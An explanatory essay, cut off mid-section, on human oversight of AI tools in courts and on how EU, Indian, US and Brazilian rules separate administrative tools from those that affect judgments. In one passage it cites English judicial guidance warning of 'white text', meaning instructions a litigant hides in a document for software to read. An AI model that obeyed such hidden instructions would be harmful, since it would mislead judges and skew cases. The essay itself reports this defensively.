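# Human oversight of AI in courts: administrative tools and tools that affect judgments

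## AI tools in courts and the people who check them

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort filings, schedule hearings, transcribe evidence, translate documents, search case law and draft rulings. Some criminal courts also use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Human oversight means people's powers and duties to monitor, correct, override or stop these systems. In a court, the people who do this are registry staff, who handle filing, listing, records and notices; law clerks, who research and draft for a judge; and judges.

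Many rules set lower requirements for administrative tools, which help to run the court, than for tools that affect judgments, whose output can influence a finding of fact, a reading of the law or an order in a particular case. Some rules are stricter, including those the judges of England and Wales set out in October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). How far judges can follow that rule depends on what the outputs are, how many arrive in a day and who reads them first.

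*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) sorts uses of AI in courts into core judicial functions such as research and drafting, court management such as case routing, and dealings with the public. HMCTS (2026), the courts service for England and Wales, says it is exploring uses including transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. One ordinary case can involve most of these uses.

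### One claim, from filing to judgment

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill, and the homeowner answers that the new roof leaks. The AI tools that might be used in this case come from several countries, and no single court necessarily has them all.

The claim arrives as an electronic filing. In Texas, a chain of programs handles this step. One monitors the queue and locks each new filing, another downloads the document and works out what kind it is, and a third compares the details the filer typed in with those in the document. A fourth then accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and a fifth enters it in the clerk's own records. Registry staff are the first people to see the result. The National Center for State Courts reports in *Improving document processing with automation* that the software got about 60% of filings right at first and almost 95% after it had learned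 from each office's data, a rate it considers better than human performance. The builder will notice if a filing is wrongly rejected, though this can mean a missed deadline, but a wrongly accepted filing stays on the record until somebody objects. Merken reports in *Un tribunal de Louisiane achète des serveurs d'IA* that a Louisiana appeal court building its own tools is also starting with intake and filing compliance. Help with memos that prepare the judge for a case may come later.

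The court next assigns the case a track and a date. Software can group similar claims and propose a procedure for each, which Ferrari and colleagues class as a moderate risk. They class the flagging of time-barred lawsuits as low risk, which seems too low. A claim that is out of time fails, so the flag is harmless only if a judge decides the point afresh. The UK government plans to test AI that identifies criminal cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. If a civil court used a similar tool, listing staff would see the output first. A mistake would usually waste a hearing or delay the builder's case by months, without affecting the decision on the merits.

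Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes pilots in which live AI transcription of hearings replaces manual note-taking and also produces case notes and hearing documents. The judge is the first to read the transcript, sometimes while the witness is still in the room, which is the best time to catch an error. But a judge who has stopped taking notes has no separate record to check the transcript against later. Legal Futures reported in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that these tools use language models to help fill gaps where the audio is poor or the silences are long, which makes both plausible text and fabricated text more likely. If the transcript drops "never" from "I never agreed to that", the judge may find as a fact that the homeowner approved the work. When a member of parliament asked whether AI transcripts would have the same evidential status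 as human ones on appeal, the minister's reply described pilots (Sackman, 2026, *Criminal Proceedings*). Solicitor News reported that ways to identify, challenge and correct errors would come before any wider use, but the minister had not yet set out what they would be.

A different weakness of translation is that the first reader may know only one of the two languages. Bar and Bench's *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'* reports an error that Justice KV Viswanathan of India's Supreme Court recalled from the AI translation of his first judgment into Hindi. "Leave granted", by which the court gives permission to appeal, was translated as approval of time off work. Any Hindi-speaking lawyer would spot that error, but a wrong tense in a witness statement would be much harder to see. A parliamentary answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, records that several Indian High Courts,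 including Karnataka, Calcutta and Allahabad, were using AI translation by March 2025, and that the Supreme Court had told the government that nobody had yet carried out an impact assessment.

AI tools can help judges learn a case file before judgment. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses one to turn filings into a timeline that would take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour to prepare, as Wu reported in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. The judge or a clerk reads such a summary first and can fairly easily check a false statement in it against the file. An omission is harder to notice because nothing in the summary points to it. If the timeline leaves out a homeowner's first complaint about a leak, for example, the judge may conclude that there was none. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for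 Judicial Office Holders* (2025) therefore requires judges to always read the underlying documents. It also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document so that software reads them but people do not.

AI tools for legal research can affect how judges read the law. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks a tool for the controlling authorities on a subject, and India is testing a research assistant for its judges, as the news agency IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). In a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh, a judge ruled on objections to a survey by citing four precedents, all invented by an AI tool, DW reported. The error was discovered only on appeal, and the case went to the Supreme Court, which refused to treat the error as an honest mistake.

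Jessner, Rodriguez and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that they decide a case before letting AI draft the reasons, which they then edit. Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, published a similar limit in a standing order that lets AI edit and summarise but leaves her to establish the facts and apply the law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. The order of work matters because a judge who sees a draft before deciding can end up adopting its conclusion. Deciding first does not prevent false citations in the draft, however. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry T. Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, issued documents with nonexistent cases and false quotations, which they traced to a clerk and an intern using AI. The lawyers in the two cases found the errors after the judges' chambers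 had missed them.

Mistakes also carry over from each step in this chain to the next. If a word is missing from the transcript, it will be missing from the summary and the draft too. A judge who checks the draft against the summary won't catch the omission, because both lack the word.

### Risk scores and language models

The builder's claim involves no risk score. Risk scores are used mainly in criminal courts, for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and they work quite differently from tools that write text.

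A risk score is calculated from a few recorded facts. A hypothetical tool might give two points for each missed court date, one for a pending charge and one for being under 23. A defendant aged 21 with one missed date and no pending charge would score three. If 30 in every 100 past defendants with three points failed to appear, the tool would report a 30% risk. The same facts produce the same score every time, and anyone who has the formula can redo the calculation. Ferrari and colleagues call this type of tool predictive AI and say its main limit is that it handles situations absent from its historical data badly. The judge may know that the defendant missed the date because of a hospital stay, but the formula does not take that into account.

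A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that a public chatbot's answer is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

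This is why models invent citations. A citation has a rigid form (two party names, a year, an abbreviation for the court or the law report, a number), and the model's training text contains a vast number of them. The model can easily continue the pattern whether or not the case exists, and the result looks exactly like a real citation. Specialist legal tools reduce the danger by searching a database first and linking each answer to what they found. In a 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites, the tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries, though both companies say their products have improved significantly since. A working link proves that the case exists, but somebody still has to read the case to check that it supports the point.

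Citations and risk scores produced by AI tools need different checks. A reviewer can show that a citation is false by looking it up, but can't show from a single case that a 30% risk of missing court was wrong, since most people with that score will turn up anyway. Testing the score requires records of many defendants, which a judge on the bench does not have.

### In the loop, on the loop

A "human in the loop" must review an output before it takes effect; for example, a clerk approves each filing or a judge signs each order. A "human on the loop" monitors a system that acts by itself, and steps in only when necessary. Human oversight covers both roles, as well as decisions to buy a tool, restrict it or switch it off.

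Human review can shrink without anybody deciding that it should. In Texas, staff began by reviewing the software's decisions and giving feedback. NCSC reports that they spent less and less time on this as accuracy rose, and it presents the change as a gain. It may well be one, but the same job title now involves much less checking.

Having a person at the right point in the process does not by itself make review meaningful. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) recounts that a UK parliamentary committee made this argument about automated decisions in September 2026, saying that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Review is therefore meaningful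 when the reviewer has the authority, information, skill and time to reject the output, and does examine it. Review by a registry clerk who needs a supervisor's consent to reject a filing does not meet this definition, however carefully the clerk reads the filing.

### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. As an example of the first, software might mark a builder's claim against a homeowner as out of time. The clerk reads a letter in the file in which the homeowner admits the debt, which restarts the limitation period, but follows the software anyway. As an example of the second, the software checks for missing signatures and fees and finds none, so the clerk passes a claim that names the wrong defendant.

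Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on a later judgment, even when the person tries to judge independently. Suppose a tool suggests £30,000 for the roof. The judge distrusts the figure, works through the invoices and awards £27,000, but would have awarded £20,000 from the same invoices without the suggestion. The judge considered all the evidence and overrode the tool, yet the tool still raised the award by £7,000. If oversight were measured by overrides, this case would count as a success.

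Neither term covers a person who relies on an accurate tool for good reason. At 95% accuracy, software that handles 1,000 filings gets 950 right. If clerks working alone would do worse, a clerk who overrode the software on a hunch would add errors. A high acceptance rate (the share of outputs that reviewers approve unchanged) therefore doesn't prove bias. Whether the reliance is justified depends on how the clerk treats the 50 wrong outputs and whether anyone has measured the tool's accuracy on this kind of filing in this court.

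### The cost of checking

If reviewers catch 80% of those 50 errors, ten still get through. To catch more, they must check all 1,000 outputs more closely, because nobody knows in advance which 50 are wrong. That uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, but an error can end up in a judgment if they check only lightly.

The conflict is sharper for some tasks than for others. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or two. Checking a summary for omissions requires reading what it summarises, so Rodriguez's clerks could fully verify his instant timeline only by redoing most of the old work. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average judge in Brazil issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day with no hearings or procedural orders, that leaves about 56 minutes for each ruling, and a single file can run to hundreds of pages.

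One option is for judges to use AI only where they can immediately recognise a good answer. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, did this in 2023 when he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, saying that he already knew the answer. Checking is then quick and fairly safe, but the tool is limited to the work judges need least help with.

Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, argues that how far courts restrain their use of AI should depend on the judicial function involved. In the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he finds the case for AI strongest in acquiring information, weaker in analysing it or proposing outcomes, and weakest in formulating reasons. This ranking is a sensible guide to what judges should keep for themselves, but a less safe guide to what needs checking, because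 transcription only acquires information, yet a transcript can settle who agreed to what. Menon also warns that a tool's design, the workflow around it or its user's habits can make a sound use unsafe.

At first, the Texas court's software ran through the weekend, and on Monday mornings staff found two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting for review. They told the project team that they always felt behind. The court now runs the software only when people are there to check it.

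## How rules separate administrative tools from tools that affect judgments

Rules that set stricter checks for tools that affect judgments differ in how they identify those tools. The European Union classifies a tool by the purpose for which its maker offers it. India's Supreme Court proposes to classify tools by the court function they serve. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC) grades uses by risk, and Brazil lists tasks and attaches conditions to them. The same drafting assistant can therefore be high risk under EU rules and low risk under Brazil's.

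### The EU test, step by step

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists uses that make a system high risk. Point 8(a) of the list covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or somebody acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar use in arbitration and other alternatives to court.

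The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give the fullest explanation of point 8(a). The consultation closed in July, but on 20 November Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not adopted the guidelines. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

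The high-risk rules do not apply yet. For Annex III systems, they start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act will cover systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, though Legal 500 notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a court installs a drafting tool in early 2027, the duties might not apply to it for more than three years.

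The provider, the company or body that develops the system, applies the test before putting the system on the market. The test starts from the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Classification also depends on who will use the system. A judicial authority is an independent body that decides cases. The term excludes the offices that manage the courts, as well as competition and data protection authorities. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but a lawyer or a party's own expert is not. Point 8(a) therefore does not cover a research tool for law firms, but it may cover the same software when it is offered to judges.

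The Act describes the task by joining "researching and interpreting" to "applying the law" with "and", but the European Commission treats help with either as enough. Help with research counts only if it goes beyond retrieval. A search engine that returns every judgment containing "roof" and "defect" only finds documents, whereas a tool that selects the precedents that fit the builder's claim against the homeowner and suggests how they apply is interpreting the law.

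Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. The Commission adds further examples, including checking that a party has paid the court fee, processing electronic signatures and looking up addresses for delivery.

A system that meets point 8(a) can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if its job is one of these:

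- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the style of a judgment;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing a file before anyone assesses it.

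A system needs to fit only one of the four exceptions, but the Commission reads them narrowly because they are meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision. Suppose that judges have fixed damages in a hundred roof cases, and one award is far from the others. Software that flags the award and explains the discrepancy could still qualify. It would no longer qualify if it worked out criteria from the other 99 cases and proposed a new figure. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. According to Legal 500, a provider relying on an exception must document its assessment beforehand and register the system.

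None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or likely behaviour. Listing defendants by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting from their age and record who will reoffend is. Annex III covers reoffending scores under law enforcement, and the Commission counts criminal courts as both law enforcement and judicial authorities. Such a score is high-risk even if it is simple or plays only a small part in the decision, provided that it comes from an AI system. The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a points table that somebody drew up by hand may fall outside it.

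### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page for people who have to apply the AI Act, collects the draft's court examples. A small change in what a tool does can change whether it counts as administrative or as affecting judgments.

| Tool | Commission's draft view | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments from the facts, the submissions and the law | High risk | Only improving the style of a judge's own draft |
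| Drafts small-claims decisions or orders for undisputed debts | High risk | No exception applies |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High risk | Searching only by keyword or general area of law |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialism, workload and holidays | Outside point 8(a) | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether the case needs a panel |
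| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
| Sorts new claims by type | Inside, but exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks |
| Lists factual questions that a judge's finished draft seems to miss | Inside, but exempt | Assessing credibility or suggesting an answer |

In the small-claims example, the Commission bases its classification on the tool's closeness to the decision. There is also a practical reason for it, because if the homeowner never replies to the builder's claim, no opponent is there to notice a mistake in the order. The classification may still look severe, since an order to pay an undisputed debt is close to clerical work and the sums can be tiny.

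The example about sorting claims is relevant to software that flags lawsuits as out of time, which *JudgeGPT* classed as low risk. Under the Commission's approach, a tool that recommended rejecting the builder's claim as late would probably lose its exemption, even if court staff reviewed every recommendation. Deciding whether a claim is late can require interpreting a letter in the file, which is a substantive assessment.

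The tool that checks a finished draft is exempt because of when it is used. The judge has already reached a view, so a list of neglected questions can only prompt the judge to reread the file. The same list at the start would suggest what the case is about. Even after the draft is finished, the list could tilt the result if it included the builder's neglected points more often than the homeowner's. A provider would have to test for that across many cases.

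The Commission's draft guidelines are least consistent on legal search. They exempt a search engine for published case law that also summarises decisions and search results, calling these narrow procedural tasks. Elsewhere they treat a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text as likely to be high risk. A company selling judges a search tool with built-in summaries could cite either passage, and if the final guidelines keep both, it will have a strong incentive to claim the exemption.

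### Combined tools and human reviewers

A single product may consist of several programs. One of the Commission's examples is a system of three programs for courts that face many near-identical claims. The first extracts the facts and groups similar cases, the second searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and the third suggests passages for the new judgment. The grouping step alone would be preparatory and could be exempt, but the Commission assesses the three programs together because their joint output can materially influence the decision.

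Without this rule, a provider could avoid the Act by splitting a drafting system into modules that each look harmless. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A procedural module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the case.

That condition is hard to apply to the chain of tools in the roof dispute. If one company sells the whole chain as a drafting system, transcription is part of a high-risk system. If the court buys its transcription software separately, the software is outside point 8(a), although its errors can end up in the same judgment. The classification then depends largely on whether a court that connects separate products has created a new system and taken on a provider's duties. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on how responsibility passes along this chain.

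The draft is much clearer on human involvement. The Commission holds that a person's presence cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. A provider cannot make a drafting tool low risk by adding a button for the judge's approval. The person's role can affect the classification only by helping to show that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the tool improves finished work.

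This seems right for courts. Almost any process that uses a tool affecting judgments will end with a judge, so point 8(a) would cover very little if the judge's presence were enough to lower the risk. Review can also shrink over time, as it did in Texas, and a classification based on it would then become wrong without anyone deciding to change it.

### India: which function of the court?

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* are also a draft, on which the court took comments until 15 July. They divide a court's functions into adjudicatory and administrative. Adjudicatory functions directly involve applying law to facts to determine somebody's rights, liabilities, status or obligations, and include hearing cases, recording evidence, framing the issues and giving judgment. All other functions are administrative, including filing,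 listing, sending notices, keeping records, calculating fees and checking new filings for defects.

A registrar could apply this division without reading a vendor's technical documents, since courts already know which staff record evidence and which prepare the daily list. The division also classes recording testimony as adjudicatory, whereas the Commission treats transcription as a technical service.

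The division affects how much checking a tool needs. Officers must take reasonable care to verify an AI output before using it, unless the tool serves only administrative functions and the court's AI Secretariat, the office responsible for such tools, has certified it as reliable. These certified tools count as verified as a class, so nobody has to check each notice or fee. Some administrative tools can also get approval within 30 days if they involve no personal data of the parties and resemble a tool already in use.

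Another exception is harder to defend. The officer responsible for a tool may waive verification by recording reasons in writing, and the draft does not limit this power to administrative work. Transcripts and translations have their own mandatory checks, and no AI system may adjudicate without a human in the loop. But for legal research and summaries, the waiver could remove the check that the division between functions is meant to ensure.

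Research is also hard to classify, because neither definition mentions it. Finding a precedent does not itself determine anyone's rights, but a judge may then rely on that precedent to determine them. The draft permits research and summarisation, subject to supervision and verification by nominated officers, but does not assign them to either function.

The draft bans risk scoring for any purpose in court processes, including bail, whether the tool is administrative or affects judgments. No authority may relax the ban. The EU, by contrast, would allow a reoffending score subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

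### The United States: how much risk?

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) supports state courts in the United States, and its guidance is voluntary. NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) lists summarising a meeting, drafting an email and retrieving data from routine filings among minimal-risk uses, for which a human on the loop is enough. Drafting a judicial opinion is a moderate-risk use. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a partnership between NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute, uses a scale that also has high and unacceptable risk levels above moderate.

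The NCSC scheme's moderate rating seems low for a draft opinion, which is the Commission's leading example of high risk, but the two labels have different purposes. The EU's high-risk label triggers legal duties for the provider, while the NCSC's moderate label is guidance on how careful a judge should be. Ratings also vary within the partnership's guidance. Thomson Reuters describes a framework for courts and lawyers that rates research tools as moderate, drafting tools as moderate to high, and decision-support tools as high.

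Under the same framework, a tool's risk level depends on how it is used, so a scheduling tool can move from minimal to high risk. NCSC likewise warns that using a tool in a way its maker did not intend increases the risk. This approach is more realistic than a fixed label, but someone in the court has to notice when the use changes. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts expects legal professionals either to understand how a tool works or to rely on an evaluation by an independent, trusted source. A small county court may have neither the expertise nor an evaluation that covers the kinds of cases it hears.

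### Brazil: who reaches the conclusion?

Brazil's rules are already in force. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, issued them in March 2025 as *Resolução Nº 615* (2025). An annex lists five high-risk and eight low-risk categories. The high-risk uses include weighing evidence, interpreting facts as crimes, and reaching conclusions about how a legal rule or precedent applies to particular facts. Quantifying damages falls under the last of these, so the tool that suggested £30,000 for the roof would be high risk.

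Drafting support is low risk if the judge supervises it and produces the final version, and if the text follows the judge's instructions, especially on the preliminary issues and the merits. For example, the use is low risk if a judge who has decided to dismiss a builder's claim asks for a draft that sets out the reasons, but high risk if the judge gives the tool the file and asks who should win.

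Brazil's rules therefore do differ from the EU's, but less than they first appear to. Both would class a system that proposes the outcome as high risk. They differ when a judge decides first and then has AI write the reasons, as several American judges say they do. Brazil classes this use as low risk. The Commission's draft has no example quite like it, and the exception for improving completed work would fit poorly, because the judge has reached a decision but has not yet written anything to improve.

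Brazil's approach has considerable merit because it follows the order in which a careful judge works and spares courts a full impact assessment for what may be little more than dictation. Its weakness is that the low-risk rating depends on the judge's supervision but also reduces outside scrutiny of that supervision. Low-risk tools need only periodic review, rather than the regular audits and continuous monitoring required for high-risk ones. A busy judge may start by giving detailed instructions and end by accepting whatever the tool proposes. The tool would then belong in the high-risk category, even though its software and its entry in the register had not changed.

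The resolution offers some protection against this by requiring courts to automatically log the use of generative AI to help write a judicial act, which gives an auditor a starting point. The log would be more useful if it also kept the judge's instructions to the AI, since they would show whether the judge had reached a decision before the draft was written.

In Brazil, the court that builds or buys a tool assesses its risk, whereas in the EU the provider does. A national committee can overrule the court's assessment, on its own initiative or on request. Like India's draft, the Brazilian resolution also bans some tools, including those that evaluate a person's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending, where the prediction forms part of the reasons for a decision.

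### Transcripts, summaries and chatbots

In the roof case, a transcript that drops "never" turns the homeowner's denial into an admission. The European Commission accepts that a transcript can become part of the evidence and that errors in it may affect fundamental rights. It still leaves transcription outside point 8(a), because the tool is meant only to record.

That is a fair reading of point 8(a), since writing down testimony is different from interpreting it, but it fits recital 61 less well. The recital excludes administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, while the Commission's footnote on transcription refers to work that does not "directly" affect it. Without the word "directly", it would be hard to exclude a tool whose transcript a court uses to decide who agreed to what. The argument for exclusion is even weaker for tools that infer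 words where the audio is poor.

Brazil also classifies transcription as low risk, but requires a responsible person to do the final review. In India, a designated officer would have to review each transcript and certify its accuracy. Either requirement would help the homeowner more than a high-risk label with no check of the transcript.

A different problem is that a summary can omit an argument. Suppose the homeowner has two defences, that the roof leaks and that the builder had agreed to a lower price. If the summary mentions only the leaks, a judge who relies on it will deduct the cost of repairs from the full bill without considering whether the bill was too high.

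Choosing which of the parties' arguments to include in a summary for a judge involves a view about which of them matter. A test that asks whether a tool recommends an outcome would miss this, because the summary recommends nothing. The Commission recognises the problem when it warns that transcription software could become high risk once it selects the key arguments. It also says that a tool that filters out documents in visa files, or labels them less useful, cannot count as narrowly procedural. On that reasoning, a tool that summarises the parties' arguments for a judge should be high risk.

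The Commission's treatment of chronologies is hard to justify because it assumes that software can reconstruct a timeline from scattered evidence without analysing it. If the file contains 400 emails, the software has to choose which ones record an event worth listing, and if two witnesses give different dates for the first leak, it has to choose a date or show both. A chronology that linked every entry to its source and displayed conflicting dates would come closer to the Commission's description. Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça places document summaries in the same low-risk category as routine case management, under the supervision of a responsible person. That risk rating seems too low when the document being summarised sets out one side's case.

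A general chatbot is the hardest tool to classify, because its maker may never have considered its use in courts. If the maker presents it as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that exclude judicial use are not enough to remove that use from the intended purpose if the advertising shows a judge using the product.

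If the maker clearly and consistently excludes judicial use and a judge still asks the chatbot to decide the roof dispute, the use is outside the intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, somebody who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high risk may take on a provider's duties. This clearly applies to a court that adopts the chatbot as its official drafting tool, but it is much less clear whether one judge typing one question has changed the product's purpose. Under the Commission's draft on courts, the circumstances of a judge's use do not decide the classification, so the judge might be misusing a system that is not high risk.

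Other rules deal with the judge's conduct more directly. Under India's draft, any use beyond a tool's approved purpose needs separate approval with written reasons. In Brazil, judges may subscribe to a private chatbot if their court offers no suitable tool and they meet conditions such as training. They may not use it for high-risk purposes. The Brazilian rule covers the case that the EU test handles badly, but it also requires judges to classify their own questions as they type, and they can easily move from "set out why the price defence fails" to "does the price defence fail?"

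### Intended purpose or actual influence

The main argument for classifying tools by intended purpose is that providers know the classification before a tool can harm anyone. They need to know it in advance to design the records, tests and controls that a high-risk system needs. The classification is also the same in every court. If it depended on a tool's actual influence, the same tool could be administrative for a judge who reads every file and high risk for one who doesn't.

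Influence is also hard to observe, because a record of overrides does not show whether a tool's output anchored the judge's decision. Measuring the effect would require an experiment or close monitoring of how judges reach decisions. India's draft would forbid AI systems that continuously monitor judges without specific legal authority, or that compromise the confidentiality of their deliberations. Courts elsewhere would probably object to such monitoring too.

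However, classifying a tool by its purpose relies on a description written by the provider, which benefits if the tool is classified as lower risk. That description is also fixed at the time of sale. A busy judge can come to read only the output of a tool sold for indexing, while the sales documents still describe it as an index. The EU test partly accounts for influence, because the exceptions in Article 6(3) cover systems that do not materially affect the outcome. But the provider assesses this based on the system's intended task, before any court has used it.

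Courts could ask whether an unnoticed error by the tool could change the court's order. They could answer this without knowing how far a particular judge relies on the tool, which would avoid much of the problem of measuring that reliance. An error in a transcript, case summary or chronology plainly could change the order, while an error by software that assigns cases around judges' holidays usually could not.

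The question does bring in some simple tools. Looking up a delivery address is on the Commission's list of purely ancillary work, yet if the software finds the wrong house, the homeowner may never learn of the claim and the builder may win by default. This risk is a reason to confirm the address before giving judgment against someone who has not replied, which takes a few minutes, but not to treat an address finder like a drafting system. The question also misses harms unrelated to the result. If anonymisation software leaves a child's name in a published judgment, it can do lasting damage without changing any order.

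Classification by intended purpose therefore works better as a starting point than as a permanent decision, and courts need a way to revise it as they learn how people use a tool. Brazil's courts must periodically review low-risk tools to see whether a change in technology or context has altered the risk, and the national committee can then reclassify them. India's draft provides for an audit at least once a year and a register of each tool's approved purpose. In the EU, a change would have to be made at a higher level than the courts. The Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list, and the Commission can add a use, such as the transcription of evidence, if it meets the Act's conditions.

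## Checking administrative tools by approval, sampling and audit

A court office can check a tool that produces hearing notices by testing it before use, inspecting a random sample of the notices, and recording what goes wrong. The alternative is for an officer to read every notice before it goes out. In an office that sends 100,000 notices a year, at a minute each, this would take about 1,700 hours, close to a full-time job, and nearly all the notices would be correct.

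The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations set out this kind of oversight in unusual detail. They are not yet in force. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, still called them a draft in October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains that each High Court's chief justice would decide when they take effect in that court and the courts below it.

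### Approval and testing

The draft requires courts to get written approval before they use an AI tool for any purpose. A new Apex Body of judges and experts gives this approval in the Supreme Court, and a committee led by judges gives it in each High Court. The approving body must first obtain an impact assessment covering the tool's design, training data, likely errors, security and arrangements for human review. The draft does not say who writes the assessment, so judges may be relying on a vendor's account of its own product.

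Testing would help with that, but the draft makes it optional. The approving body may order a trial "in suitable cases". The trial must run on an isolated system for a limited time and measure accuracy and fairness, among other things. Its output may not be used in a real decision. For example, a court could run a listing tool on last year's cases and compare its lists with those staff drew up.

Leaving this to discretion is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI. An authority that refuses a tool must record its reasons, and the refusal must be reasonable. The most convincing reason would be a measured error rate, which the authority won't have without a trial.

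Ireland's Courts Service tested several AI projects and never put them into use because they were too inaccurate, incomplete or risky, according to Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*. These included work on anonymising judgments and a chatbot for staff. Anonymisation is also one of the EU's standard examples of purely ancillary work, so a tool can be clearly administrative in law and still not be good enough to use.

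The 30-day approval that India's AI Secretariat could give some administrative tools excludes those that involve the parties' personal data. That would rule out software that issues summonses, which carry names and addresses, and software that checks new filings, which reads the whole claim. A tool that allocates courtrooms might qualify if it works like one that the full approving body has already approved, though two tools that do the same job can have very different error rates. The draft is unclear on whether a tool approved this way still needs an impact assessment.

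### Verified as a class

The second proviso to regulation 8(3) treats administrative tools as verified as a class if the AI Secretariat certifies that they have "established reliability". This is a reasonable way to handle notices, but the draft does not define that phrase.

The draft sets no maximum error rate and no minimum sample. Certificates have no expiry date and don't have to name the languages or types of case used in testing. Regulation 8(1) makes officers solely accountable for decisions they make with AI's help, and they cannot plead that the AI was wrong. An officer could therefore have to answer for an error that the same rules excused them from checking for.

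The draft has separate human checks for transcripts, for translations, and for software that looks for forged documents or fraud in administrative work. A person must review all of the forgery and fraud software's outputs before anyone acts on them. The draft describes this use as administrative, so the division between administrative and adjudicatory work does not alone determine how much review a tool needs. A false accusation of forgery does immediate harm, whichever kind of work it arises in. The draft does not specify whether a class certificate could replace these specific checks, though the sensible reading is that it could not.

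Legal status aside, most notices are entirely correct, while almost every long transcript contains some wrong words. A certificate for the transcription software therefore cannot assure a judge that a particular transcript is correct on the point that matters.

Anonymisation is the odd one out. The draft permits it without any special human check, and since it determines nobody's rights it appears to count as administrative, so a certificate could cover it. That seems a mistake, because a court can reissue a faulty notice but cannot recall a name once people have copied it. In England and Wales, AI suggests what to remove and the judge remains responsible for the final version, as Sir Colin Birss told the legal press in Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies*. ("Jigsaw identification" is working out who somebody is by combining harmless-looking details.)

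The High Court in the Indian state of Kerala requires a human countersignature on all AI outputs, according to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*. It has also made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, the Hindi-language news site Jagran reports. Countersigning makes sense for witness statements, but with routine notices the court would probably learn more from a few hundred careful checks than from 100,000 signatures.

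### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the AI Secretariat checks 300 notices chosen at random and finds every one correct. The true error rate could still be above zero.

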